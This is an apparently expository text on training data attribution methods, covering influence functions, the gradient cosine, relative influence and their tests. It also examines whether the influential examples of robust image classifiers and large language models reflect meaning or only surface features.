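A training example contributes a lot to a prediction only if its error and its feature similarity to the query are both large. The contribution can also be negative, so examples that resemble the query can be among the most harmful. Yeh and colleagues examined a case where a network mistook an antelope for a deer. They found that the training images counting against "antelope" included many that showed antelopes beside other animals but were labelled as the other animal.

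### How a badly fitted example comes first

Suppose a network classifies images as car, truck or ship. For a query labelled "car", it gives probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, so the output error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Two training photographs have features equally similar to the query's, so only their errors affect their ranking. One is a car that the network fits well. The other is labelled "ship", but the network gives "truck" a probability of 90 per cent.

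| Training example | Output error | Dot product with the query's error | Length of error | Cosine with the query's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, fitted well | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Ship, fitted badly | (0.05, 0.9, −0.95) | 0.070 | 1.31 | 0.14 |

The ship ranks first, although it has a different label and the network makes a quite different prediction for it. Extra training on the ship would make the network put less probability on "truck", the query's main rival class. This effect adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the score, more than the other two terms subtract.

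The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how closely their directions match. The car scores far higher on this measure. But the cosine doesn't reflect how much an example matters. If the network gave the training car a 99.9 per cent probability of being a car, its error might be (−0.001, 0.0005, 0.0005). The cosine would still be 0.98, while the dot product would fall to 0.00045.

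### Three tests of similarity

Hanawa and colleagues asked which scores suit an explanation of the form "this is a car because similar training images were cars". They proposed three minimum requirements:

- Model randomisation test: rank the training examples once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. The two rankings should be almost uncorrelated, because a method that gives the same list for both ignores what the network has learned.
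- Identical class test: the top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the query.
- Identical subclass test: merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a network on those. The top-ranked example should come from the query's original class. If cars and frogs share a large class, for instance, a query showing a car should retrieve a car.

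The tests covered two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks, with 500 queries in each of ten repetitions. The table gives the average share of queries that passed.

| Method | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
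| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden activations | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures of influence functions and the gradient dot product to a few training examples with extremely large gradients. Under the dot product, an example whose gradient is ten times as long as another's scores higher whenever its cosine with the query exceeds 0.1, even if the other is perfectly aligned. The same argument applies to influence functions, using gradients rescaled by the curvature. On CIFAR-10, the same few images ranked first for queries from many classes. With a small convolutional network, the class match for influence functions was 0.10, no better than chance among ten classes.

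Size does not explain every failure. Relative influence, which divides out the size, scored 0.99 on one set of questions but only 0.12 on CIFAR-10 with the same convolutional network. A similar measure that uses the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian rose from 0.20 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 when normalised, so the curvature estimate may also have contributed to the failure.

The near-perfect class match of the gradient cosine is weak evidence that a model represents objects well, because the output errors already contain the labels. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine retrieved an image of the predicted class for every query, compared with 26 per cent of queries for the cosine of the raw pixels. The model classified only 35 per cent of test images correctly, so the perfect match is unlikely to come from a good representation of the objects.

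The subclass test is more informative because the training labels no longer distinguish the original classes. The cosine of the output errors alone did no better than chance on this test. The full gradient cosine scored 0.753, but much of that success requires no learned representation, since the cosine of the raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, reached 0.621.

A later replication shows how much the results for influence functions depend on the network. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) computed influence for the last layer only. On MNIST, the method scored 0.107 on the class test and 0.096 on the subclass test, both at chance level. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.835 and 0.480. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network did worse because its last layer has far fewer parameters.

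### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces its readers. Hanawa and colleagues use the randomisation test as a minimum check of faithfulness and the other two as checks of plausibility. They argue that if the explanation for a prediction of "cat" is a picture of a dog, people will think the prediction is wrong and may ignore it even when it is right.

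These two aims can conflict. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the grey road beneath them, a faithful list for a car might include trucks on grey roads, and it would fail the class test because it reflected that shortcut. The randomisation test cannot establish that a list is faithful, since it only rules out methods that ignore the trained parameters, and a method that ranked examples by a meaningless function of those parameters would pass.

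The distinction matters to anyone who treats influential examples as evidence of semantic content. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) chose the gradient cosine partly because its results on these tests suggested that the examples it selects would be "meaningful from a human perspective". This is a sensible way to choose explanations for people to read, but if researchers choose a score because its examples look meaningful, finding that its next examples also look meaningful is weak evidence about the network.

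The subclass test is also fair only if a network trained on merged classes still distinguishes the original ones. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the hidden activations, and found fairly clear clusters for MNIST and the question dataset but vague ones for CIFAR-10 and news articles. Because the test assumes that the network encodes the original classes, using the scores as evidence of that encoding needs independent support.

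### What normalising gives up

*RelatIF* was designed to stop the same outliers and mislabelled examples from explaining every prediction. Instead of asking how much an example affects the query, it asks how much it affects the query for a given amount of disturbance to the model. There are two versions:

θ-relative influence = (g_q · H⁻¹ g_z) / ‖H⁻¹ g_z‖

ℓ-relative influence = (g_q · H⁻¹ g_z) / √(g_z · H⁻¹ g_z)

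The first version measures disturbance by how far the parameters move. The second, which is the relative influence that Hanawa and colleagues tested, uses the expected squared change in the loss. Both are equivalent to ranking examples by a cosine, and with very heavy damping their rankings are close to those of the gradient cosine.

In the model that makes a single guess for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, both versions of relative influence keep the sign of each effect but lose its size. For the query at 3, the influence scores were 3, 2, 1 and −6. The model's only parameter can move only up or down, so both versions turn these scores into 1, 1, 1 and −1.

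In larger models, normalising makes the lists much more specific to each query. When influence functions selected the five most influential images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images. The network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence, the normalised version, selected over 26,000 different images, with an average probability above 0.9.

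The lists from relative influence also look more relevant. For the Russian surname "Vasyukov", influence functions returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, including Nasikan and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". This does not settle what the network encodes, because the ending is both a spelling pattern and a real sign that a surname is Russian.

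*RelatIF* measures the loss in actual influence in a retraining experiment with logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 queries, it removes the top-ranked training image and retrains the model with the same random seed.

| Image removed | Mean change in query loss | Mean change in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Top by influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Top by θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
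| Top by ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Normalising reduced the effect on the query by about a fifth and the disturbance to the parameters by nine-tenths. The standard errors for the query loss are between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the one-fifth reduction is uncertain. The nearest neighbour had less than half the effect of the most influential image, which again suggests that similarity alone does not identify the most influential examples.

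Normalising is a worse choice for finding errors in the data. Yolcu and colleagues mislabelled some MNIST training images and ranked all the images by their total absolute scores across the test set. On a scale where random order gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, influence functions scored 0.991. A similarity measure that divides by the length of the training gradient scored 0.030, ranking the mislabelled images almost last.

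The order reversed when the researchers looked for a shortcut. They made the same alteration to some training images of one class and to test images of other classes, then kept the test images that the network now assigned to the first class. The normalised score ranked an altered training image first for 97.7 per cent of these test images. Influence functions never did, even though the altered training images had taught the network the shortcut.

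Even ranking by cosine similarity can return the same examples for many queries. Suppose two query gradients are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). A training gradient of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.98 with both because it points in the direction they share. It may rank first for both queries without showing how they differ.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found this pattern in four music-generating models. They scored 30,000 ten-second training clips for 480 generated pieces and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from each clip's average over all the pieces. For the gradient dot product, this share was between 11 and 40 per cent depending on the model, compared with 0.2 per cent expected by chance. The cosine, which divides by the length of the gradient, gave almost the same share because a clip's average score was nearly unrelated to that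 length. Methods that weighted the gradients by their covariance, used as a substitute for curvature, reduced the share considerably.

The shared part of the scores at least partly reflected real influence, since retraining without the clips with the highest average scores made the generated pieces less likely under the model than retraining without random clips did. Han and colleagues also grouped the pieces by which clips influenced them. At best, two pieces in the same group had a 20 per cent chance of sharing a genre, against 8 per cent for random groups, so most of the pattern in the scores did not follow the categories that listeners use.

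### Gradients and embeddings rank texts differently

For language models, researchers often measure similarity in meaning with an embedding model, the kind of network that Bao and colleagues used to shortlist texts. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found a negligible rank correlation between embedding methods and gradient methods, which estimate influence. This suggests that the most influential texts are not simply the most similar ones.

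One study compared 12 methods: four based on gradients, three on the model's own activations or attention patterns, two on embedding models and three on shared words. It fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks and scored 1,000 random training texts for each of the 35 fine-tuned models. The lack of agreement between gradient and embedding methods was stable across models, so it probably isn't specific to one network.

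They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type. Ordinary gradient scores predicted those of a Hessian-based method well, even though the two sets of rankings had almost no correlation. This may be partly because the test fits a separate weight for each query and allows negative weights. A method that ranked every text in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor.

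Correlation over random texts is a harsh test, because most of the texts have little to do with the query and their order hardly matters. Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected texts. In mathematics and coding, neighbours often shared a way of breaking down a problem or formatting an answer. Refusals of unsafe requests often appeared near statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date, although the topics were unrelated. This happened whether they measured similarity with gradients or an embedding model.

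The study did not retrain models without the selected texts, so it cannot show which ranking is closer to the actual effects. Its Hessian-based method also used DataInf's approximation, which has performed poorly in other tests. Even so, the result means researchers cannot use embedding similarity as a stand-in for influence or assume that a high influence score means a similar topic.

### What an inference to encoded content needs

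Suppose the ten most influential images for a query all show cars. Concluding that the network encodes the category "car" would still require accurate influence scores, a ranking that did not result from labels or gradient size, a fair measure of similarity, and evidence against other explanations.

The scores must be accurate for the network under study, especially for the top-ranked examples. A close match with the proximal Bregman response would be good evidence of this. Cosine similarity does not estimate the size of an effect, so anyone who ranks by it should also check that the selected examples matter, for instance by removing or reweighting them. Otherwise, the top-ranked examples may have similar gradients but barely affect the network.

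One can test whether shared labels alone explain the similarity by ranking only the training images with the query's label and checking whether the highest-ranked ones are still more like the query than random images from that class. One can also keep the picture of the car but change its label to "truck". If the top-ranked examples switch from cars to trucks, the ranking depended on the label. The simplest way to check for an effect of gradient size is to count how often the same examples appear for unrelated queries, even when the score is a cosine.

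Researchers should choose a measure of similarity before anyone sees the lists of examples. People who judge the similarity of pictures or texts should not know which method selected them, and should also judge random examples and examples retrieved with an untrained network. Checking whether labels match, as Utrera and colleagues did to compare robust and natural image models, avoids subjective judgement, but the problem with labels still applies. Similarity scores from an embedding model depend on how that model represents the examples, so agreement with them may be evidence about the embedding model as much as about the model being explained.

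Even a fair judge may attribute an example's influence to the wrong shared property. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated content from answer format, which usually occur together in test questions for language models. They took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and code, and put each set into seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice with four lettered options, and JSON, a structured data format. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' gradients in eight models.

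After correcting for noise in individual gradients, alignment was about 0.4 between the gradients of different questions with the same type of answer, and about 0 between those of the same questions with different types of answer. Someone who saw science questions retrieved for a science question might conclude that they were retrieved for their subject, when they were retrieved for their multiple-choice format.

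This is strong evidence that format can produce apparent matches in meaning, but it doesn't show that influence scores never reflect meaning. Kim and colleagues used gradients without curvature and measured the loss only on the answers, which were often a single letter or word. They also averaged over whole datasets, so a few pairs of questions could still have matched by subject. Researchers can use the same design in other cases by varying the proposed content and the alternative explanation separately and checking which one the scores change with.

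For images, it also helps to know which part of a training example produced its score. Bacha and George compute how the gradient cosine changes with each pixel of the training image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, their map highlights the person when the query is labelled "person" and the dog when it is labelled "dog". A map like this could show that training images of cars scored highly because of the road in them. It wouldn't show whether the network responded to a highlighted car's shape or its colour. Testing that would require more images, in which shape and colour vary independently.

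## Do influential images show that a classifier encodes what people see?

Influential images can show that two classifiers rely on different kinds of similarity, but they have not yet shown that either one encodes the categories people see. The main evidence comes from Utrera and colleagues, who found that the most influential training image shared the query image's label much more often in a network trained to resist small changes to its input than in a normally trained one. Labels, gradient sizes and image resolution could all have contributed to this difference.

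### One fish, two classifiers

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each. One was Inception v3, a deep network already trained on ImageNet, and they retrained only its last layer. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares images by their pixel values. They picked a clownfish photograph that both models classified correctly and scored every training image by its influence on each model's prediction.

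For the support vector machine, training images far from the query in pixel values had almost no influence. Among the nearer images, those of fish mostly helped the prediction and those of dogs mostly harmed it. Influence in Inception depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful images had the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the two most helpful to the support vector machine resembled the query only superficially. Koh and Liang concluded that two models can make the same correct prediction in very different ways.

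The support vector machine's result follows from its RBF kernel, which measures the similarity of two images as e^(−γd²), where d is their pixel distance and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, the similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so distant images can have little influence. The result is a useful check on the method because the scores matched an answer known in advance.

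Inception's result is harder to interpret. Every fish had the same label in this task, so the label can't explain why clownfish came first. But Inception had already learned ImageNet's separate class for clownfish. Clownfish also have a striking orange and white pattern, and a network that recognised only that pattern could produce the same list. The comparison covers one query and two images per model.

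Koh and Liang found that a dog ranked fifth among the training images that most helped Inception classify a fish. Dog and fish have opposite labels, so their output errors point in opposite directions, and the dog can help only if its features, once rescaled by the curvature, also point away from the fish's. The dog ranked highly because Inception treated it as very different from the fish, so anyone who took its rank as a sign of resemblance would have been misled.

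A further experiment shows how poorly an image's appearance can reflect a network's features. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find tiny pixel changes to a training image that most increase the loss on a test image. Retraining Inception's last layer with one altered image out of 1,800 changed the prediction for 335 of 591 test images. People couldn't see the alterations, which moved the pixel values by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The same alterations moved Inception's features by about the full average distance between a training image's features and the centre of its class in feature space.

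### Training on altered images

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes like these. Instead of the average loss on the training images, it minimises the average of the worst losses that small alterations can cause:

average over images of [maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the alteration and ε the limit on its size. Utrera and colleagues used a network trained as follows:

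1. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel of a training image.
2. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink the total alteration if it exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat until there have been 20 steps.
4. Update the network's parameters using the altered image and the original label.

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and the limit was 3. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An alteration at the limit, spread evenly across them, changes each value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

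*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple case to explain how this affects what a network can learn. Suppose one pixel perfectly separates two classes, but its value differs between them by less than ε. An ordinary network can use that pixel, but an adversarially trained one can't, because an allowed alteration makes the classes look the same. Features that remain predictive under such alterations are called robust features. Relying on them lowers accuracy. On ImageNet itself, the robust network that Utrera and colleagues used was 57.9 per cent accurate, compared with 76.1 per cent for the ordinary one.

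### Label matches after fine-tuning

Both networks were ResNet-50s. Utrera and colleagues gave each a new last layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it together with the last three convolutional blocks, which contain nine of the 50 main layers. They kept the earlier layers fixed. They used the same 3,200 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images for both networks, without adversarial alterations. Any difference in the networks' influential images should therefore come from the earlier ImageNet training or from chance in fine-tuning.

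The researchers scored the 3,200 training images for every CIFAR-10 test image and counted how often the labels matched. The last column gives the rates expected if the images were picked at random from ten equally common classes.

| Measure | Robust | Natural | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential image has the query's label | 78.6% | 55.1% | 10% |
| At least three of the top five have the query's label | 77.3% | 53.8% | 0.9% |

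They also showed the most influential image for one random query from each class. The robust network's top images often looked more like the queries than the natural network's did. One example is the blue car mentioned earlier. Another is an orange truck, for which the robust network's top image was a similar orange truck and the natural network's was a blue and white truck.

Utrera and colleagues inferred that the robust network had learned the new classes by associating each image with similar examples, as people do when they learn a concept. They argued that a gap of about 5 percentage points in test accuracy could not explain such a large gap in label matches. They also concluded that this semantic content at least partly explains why robust networks do better on a new dataset after fine-tuning.

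### Is accuracy the right comparison?

The argument about accuracy is sound but limited. With 3,200 images, average accuracy was 87.6 per cent for the robust network and 83.8 per cent for the natural one, a difference of 3.8 points. If the top image always matched when a network classified the query correctly and never matched when it was wrong, the match rates would also differ by only 3.8 points, but the observed difference was 23.5 points.

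Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different gradients. Labels enter the influence score through the output errors, so high scores on the identical class test are weak evidence of a good representation. The match rate on CIFAR-10 varies widely between ordinary networks, from 10 per cent in Hanawa and colleagues' tests to 83.5 per cent in Yolcu and colleagues', slightly above the robust network's rate. Those studies calculated influence differently and compared labels with the predicted class, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they still show that adversarial training isn't necessary for a high match rate.

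Gradient size could lower the natural network's rate even if its features were just as good. After 150 passes over 3,200 images, a network may fit nearly all of them well and leave a few with large errors. Those few can have large gradients and rank first for queries from many classes. Utrera and colleagues divided each network's scores by a single overall measure of their size before displaying them, but this doesn't change any ranking.

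The inverse Hessian may be another source of error. The paper uses a pseudo-inverse, which is meant to ignore flat directions, but keeps every direction with a singular value above 10⁻²⁰. Rounding can give a flat direction an apparent curvature of, say, 10⁻¹⁰, and the inverse then multiplies any gradient in that direction by 10 billion. The paper also doesn't specify which parameters the Hessian covers. The three fine-tuned blocks have about 15 million parameters, so their full Hessian would have over 200 trillion entries. The calculation probably covered far fewer parameters, perhaps only those in the last layer, where the labels affect the score most directly.

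The measure is also coarse, because a match doesn't show which shared property the network responded to. In the truck example, both networks chose a truck, so both would count as matches. The robust network's choice looks better because it is also orange, but colour is a surface property. The ten displayed queries therefore suggest that the robust network's influential images look more like the query, which doesn't necessarily mean that they share more of its meaning.

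### Controls for the competing explanations

The table gives a test for each explanation, and the result that would support it.

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels produce the matches | Fine-tune both networks only to separate animals from vehicles, then count matches on the original ten classes | The robust network loses its lead |
| A few large gradients dominate | Use relative influence, which divides out gradient size, and count how many different images rank first | The natural network catches up |
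| The robust network is more accurate | Fine-tune the natural network on 6,400 images, including the original 3,200, and rank only those 3,200 | The difference shrinks |
| Robust features suit blurry images | Repeat the comparison with sharp photographs and with reduced copies of them | The robust network leads only on the reduced copies |
| The images match in colour | Rank only images with the query's label, before and after recolouring the query | The top images change with the colour |

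The test for accuracy is easy to run because the natural network averaged 87.3 per cent with 6,400 images, almost the same as the robust network with half as many. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would also help, because K and Søgaard found that influence scores from two networks trained on the same data could be almost unrelated. Utrera and colleagues give no range for their match rates across training runs.

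The claim that semantic content explains transfer needs a separate test. Utrera and colleagues also trained one network on ImageNet with a single alteration step instead of 20, and another with random noise added to the images. The single-step network transferred almost as well as the main robust one, while the noise-trained network gained less. If the claim is right, the networks' match rates should follow the same order. But the paper reports match rates only for the main pair and only on CIFAR-10, where the gain from robust training was modest. With the same number of training images, the gain was 11.2 points on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

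Even if the match rates followed that order, they might not explain the better transfer. A representation that separates the ten classes well would raise both the accuracy and the number of label matches.

### Evidence from the representations themselves

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined robust representations without using influence scores. They altered one photograph until its representation was close to that of an unrelated photograph. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered photograph often still looked like the original. A network can therefore have nearly the same activations for two images that people would say have nothing in common.

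When they repeated this with a robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the second photograph. This also worked when they started from random noise, and with pictures from classes the network hadn't seen in training. Matching the second photograph's representation closely required changing the first photograph much more than adversarial training had allowed.

Feature visualisation instead changes an image to maximise a single activation. Engstrom and colleagues found that this produced recognisable features with the robust network, and that maximising the same activation from different starting images gave the same kind of feature. With the ordinary network, it usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people.

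These experiments are better evidence about representations than label matches are, because neither uses the query's label or the size of a training gradient. They support the idea that robust networks encode more of what people see in a picture. But if a picture can be approximately redrawn from its representation, that representation must hold a lot of information about colour, position and outline, so two orange trucks would have similar representations even in a network with no category for trucks. The ordinary network's failure also involves images built to deceive it, and may not occur with pairs of normal photographs.

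Utrera and colleagues report that recognisable features persist after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. However, they visualised networks in which they had fine-tuned only the last layer. The visualised activations come just before that layer, so fine-tuning couldn't have changed them. The networks in the influence experiment had three retrained blocks, so their features may have changed.

### Shape, texture and resolution

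People mostly recognise objects by shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks rely more on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet to study this difference. The dataset replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so a cat might keep its outline but have the surface of an oil painting. Without further training, Utrera and colleagues' robust network classified 20.1 per cent of these pictures correctly, and the natural network 11.4 per cent. After fine-tuning on them, the figures were 64.2 and 36.1 per cent.

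The robust network therefore depends less on texture, which fits the claim that it uses properties closer to those people use. But reduced dependence on texture doesn't seem to be enough to explain why robust networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues compared them with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and the robust networks transferred better to every dataset they tested.

Utrera and colleagues also tested more directly what the representations contain. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its last activations, in effect a probe. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network reached 95.5 per cent accuracy and the best ordinary one 81.3 per cent. A linear classifier can therefore separate the ten categories more easily using robust activations. This result supports their conclusion about CIFAR-10 more strongly than the label matches do, although it doesn't show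 which visual properties distinguish the categories.

But on photographs of pet breeds, the two kinds of network were almost equal, at 92.1 and 91.9 per cent. Image resolution may partly explain this. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network makes them blurry. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 of their datasets to that size and enlarged them again, the effect of robustness on accuracy became almost the same as on CIFAR-10. They considered this suggestive rather than conclusive, and did not settle why robust networks transfer well.

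Utrera and colleagues found a similar pattern with Caltech-101, a set of sharper photographs of 101 kinds of object. With the photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the robust network scored 83.7 per cent and the natural one 79.1. The researchers interpret this as further evidence of a preference for shape, but it could also mean that the natural network depends on fine detail that small images lack. If so, its influential CIFAR-10 images may be weak evidence of how it represents sharp photographs.

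### Influential images in ordinary networks

No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison of robust and natural models, but later studies have looked at influential images in other vision models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used a ResNet-50 on 102 kinds of flower and a vision transformer on 101 kinds of food. For a picture of a samosa, the most helpful training images were other samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour. The most harmful included images of gyoza and apple pie, which look similar but have different labels.

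A network apparently trained without adversarial training can also have influential images that share the query's label and look. The harmful images are informative because a shared label can't explain them. But output errors can affect which classes appear. If the network partly mistakes a samosa query for gyoza, training on gyoza images tends to harm its prediction for that query. The network presumably confuses the two because their features are similar, but the list of influential images alone can't show whether the similarity is in shape, colour or the plate.

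The scores predicted the effects of retraining on random halves of the data reasonably well. Zhu and Cangelosi report linear datamodelling scores of 0.46 for the flowers and 0.43 for the food. The visual evidence is weaker because it consists of selected queries and includes no comparison with images chosen by pixel similarity or by an untrained network.

### When a correct match hides a shortcut

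An influential image can have the right label and show the right object even when the network relies on something else. Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, the most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and Bacha and George's map of that image showed that the influence came largely from the square. The label match rate still counts this as a success, and a person who saw only the two images might conclude that the network had connected two sheep.

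A standard saliency map of the test image highlighted the sheep, because that image had no square. The map of the training image revealed the square's influence, which was not apparent from the test image or the label match. When Bacha and George added the square to a larger share of the training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the maps gave the square more importance.

They also tested whether such maps identify pixels that matter. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 queries, they took 20 influential images that the network hadn't trained on, kept only some of the pixels and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. They then trained the network for one step on the result. Keeping the 20 per cent of pixels ranked highest lowered the query's loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20 per cent raised it by 0.083. The difference was no longer clear once they kept 70 per cent.

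This is good evidence that the maps contain information about the effect of a training step. However, the random pixels were scattered, while the highest-ranked pixels may form connected areas that preserve more of the object, so random patches would be a fairer comparison. All these experiments used the gradient cosine, so they don't show that maps based on influence functions would do as well.

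### Different examples, similar internal features

The influential examples can change without the representation changing to the same extent. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, studied captioning, chest X-rays and questions about pictures in two models that take both images and text. They used EK-FAC to score training examples and then divided each score among internal features. They obtained the features by training a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents the model's activations using a few active features at a time.

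They calculated the scores for each query with and without its image. Across the six combinations of model and task, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of training examples ranged from −0.80 to −0.56. The correlation between the two rankings of internal features ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Removing the image therefore reversed much of the order of the examples but largely preserved the order of the features.

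Unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero, so the negative values suggest that something systematic reversed the order, possibly a change in which examples had large gradients. The stability of the features may also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Even so, the result is a reason not to compare robust and natural networks by their top images alone, since networks with similar internal features can have very different top images.

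One of their examples also shows that training images can look relevant to people but be influential partly because of something other than the main object. For a photograph of medicine, the influential training images contained cough medicine and similar containers. The features that made them influential included the medicine and the bottle, but also the wooden surface underneath.

### What people make of the examples

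Utrera and colleagues themselves judged the similarity of their ten sets of images. Studies with independent participants have mostly measured other things. In a 2019 experiment cited in *RelatIF*, Zhou and colleagues showed people influential training examples alongside a model's predictions and measured how much those people trusted the model. This doesn't show whether the examples resembled the query or helped anyone understand what the model had learned.

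Examples can also affect how people judge a prediction. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which participants judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Participants who also saw the nearest training examples considered the network's mistakes less incorrect than the others did, though the examples didn't change their opinions of its correct answers. The experiment used nearest neighbours rather than influential examples, but the same effect could make a list of influential images seem more meaningful than it is.

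A better test would ask people to work out what a classifier uses when the researchers already know the answer. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this for other kinds of explanation in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, with 240 participants and artificial images whose attributes they could control. People who only compared images with the model's predictions identified the relevant attributes better than people who received concept-based explanations. Researchers could test influential images in the same way by showing one group the top-ranked training images and another group random training images with the same labels. If the first group identified the relevant attributes no better than the second, the influential images would have given people no useful information beyond the labels.

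## Do a language model's influential texts share its meaning or only its wording?

Influential texts can share an answer's meaning or only its wording. In small language models, the texts that most influence an answer often share only short strings of words with it, while in larger models many also share its subject or method. An influence score measures how much extra training on a text would raise the probability of the answer after the given prompt, which isn't quite the same as either kind of similarity. Some texts score highly without stating the answer, and some that state it barely raise its probability.

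### A shortcut in an early language model

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, with 10,000 examples each: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. As a check, they removed the 10 per cent of training examples that most supported each prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence fell by 6.0 per cent on the first task and 11.6 per cent on the second. Removing random examples lowered it by 1.7 per cent on the first task and barely changed it on the second.

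BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training example that most supported this prediction paired the sentence "Because you're having fun" with itself, and another supportive example paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In both pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first, though neither pair has anything to do with managers or secretaries. The examples that most opposed the prediction also reused words, but they were labeled as pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

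This suggests that BERT relied partly on repeated words, a shortcut that would fail if the manager and the secretary swapped roles. The influential examples shared neither the test item's subject nor its vocabulary, so a search based only on subject and vocabulary would have missed the connection.

### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues did the first such study of large language models, using models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some of their queries were simple sentences to complete, and many others were answers from a conversational assistant. They scored passages from the pretraining data by the effect each had on the log-probability of the answer given the prompt, so a positive score means the passage makes the answer more likely.

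The assistant was a fine-tuned model, larger than any of the four models in the study. The influence scores therefore help explain how pretraining made such an answer possible, rather than why the assistant gave it.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the 52-billion-parameter model's answers to eight queries drew on many texts rather than any single one. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

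They also checked that the method could detect copying. For six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential texts all contained nearly the same words as the query, regardless of model size. They found no clear case of such copying in the assistant's ordinary answers.

### One arithmetic question at two model sizes

One query is a word problem about how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer includes the calculation, 48 + 24 = 72.

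For the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues show one influential text, which comes from a lawsuit about a lift accident. It discusses whether the clips that held the lift car were safety devices and contains no arithmetic. They skipped five higher-ranked texts that only repeated tokens such as "add".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text solves a trigonometry problem. The second adds up how many friends each of four girls has and calculates averages, explaining each step in words. Its method is much closer to the query's, but it also shares the words "friends" and "in total" with the query. The trigonometry problem's influence is harder to explain by shared vocabulary.

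The table gives the texts displayed for this query and four others, with their influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up sales of clips | Lawsuit about lift clips (0.411) | Averaging numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Refusing to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Text on parody that also says "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Designing safe goals for an AI agent (0.126) |
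| Completing a binary search program with disguised variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |
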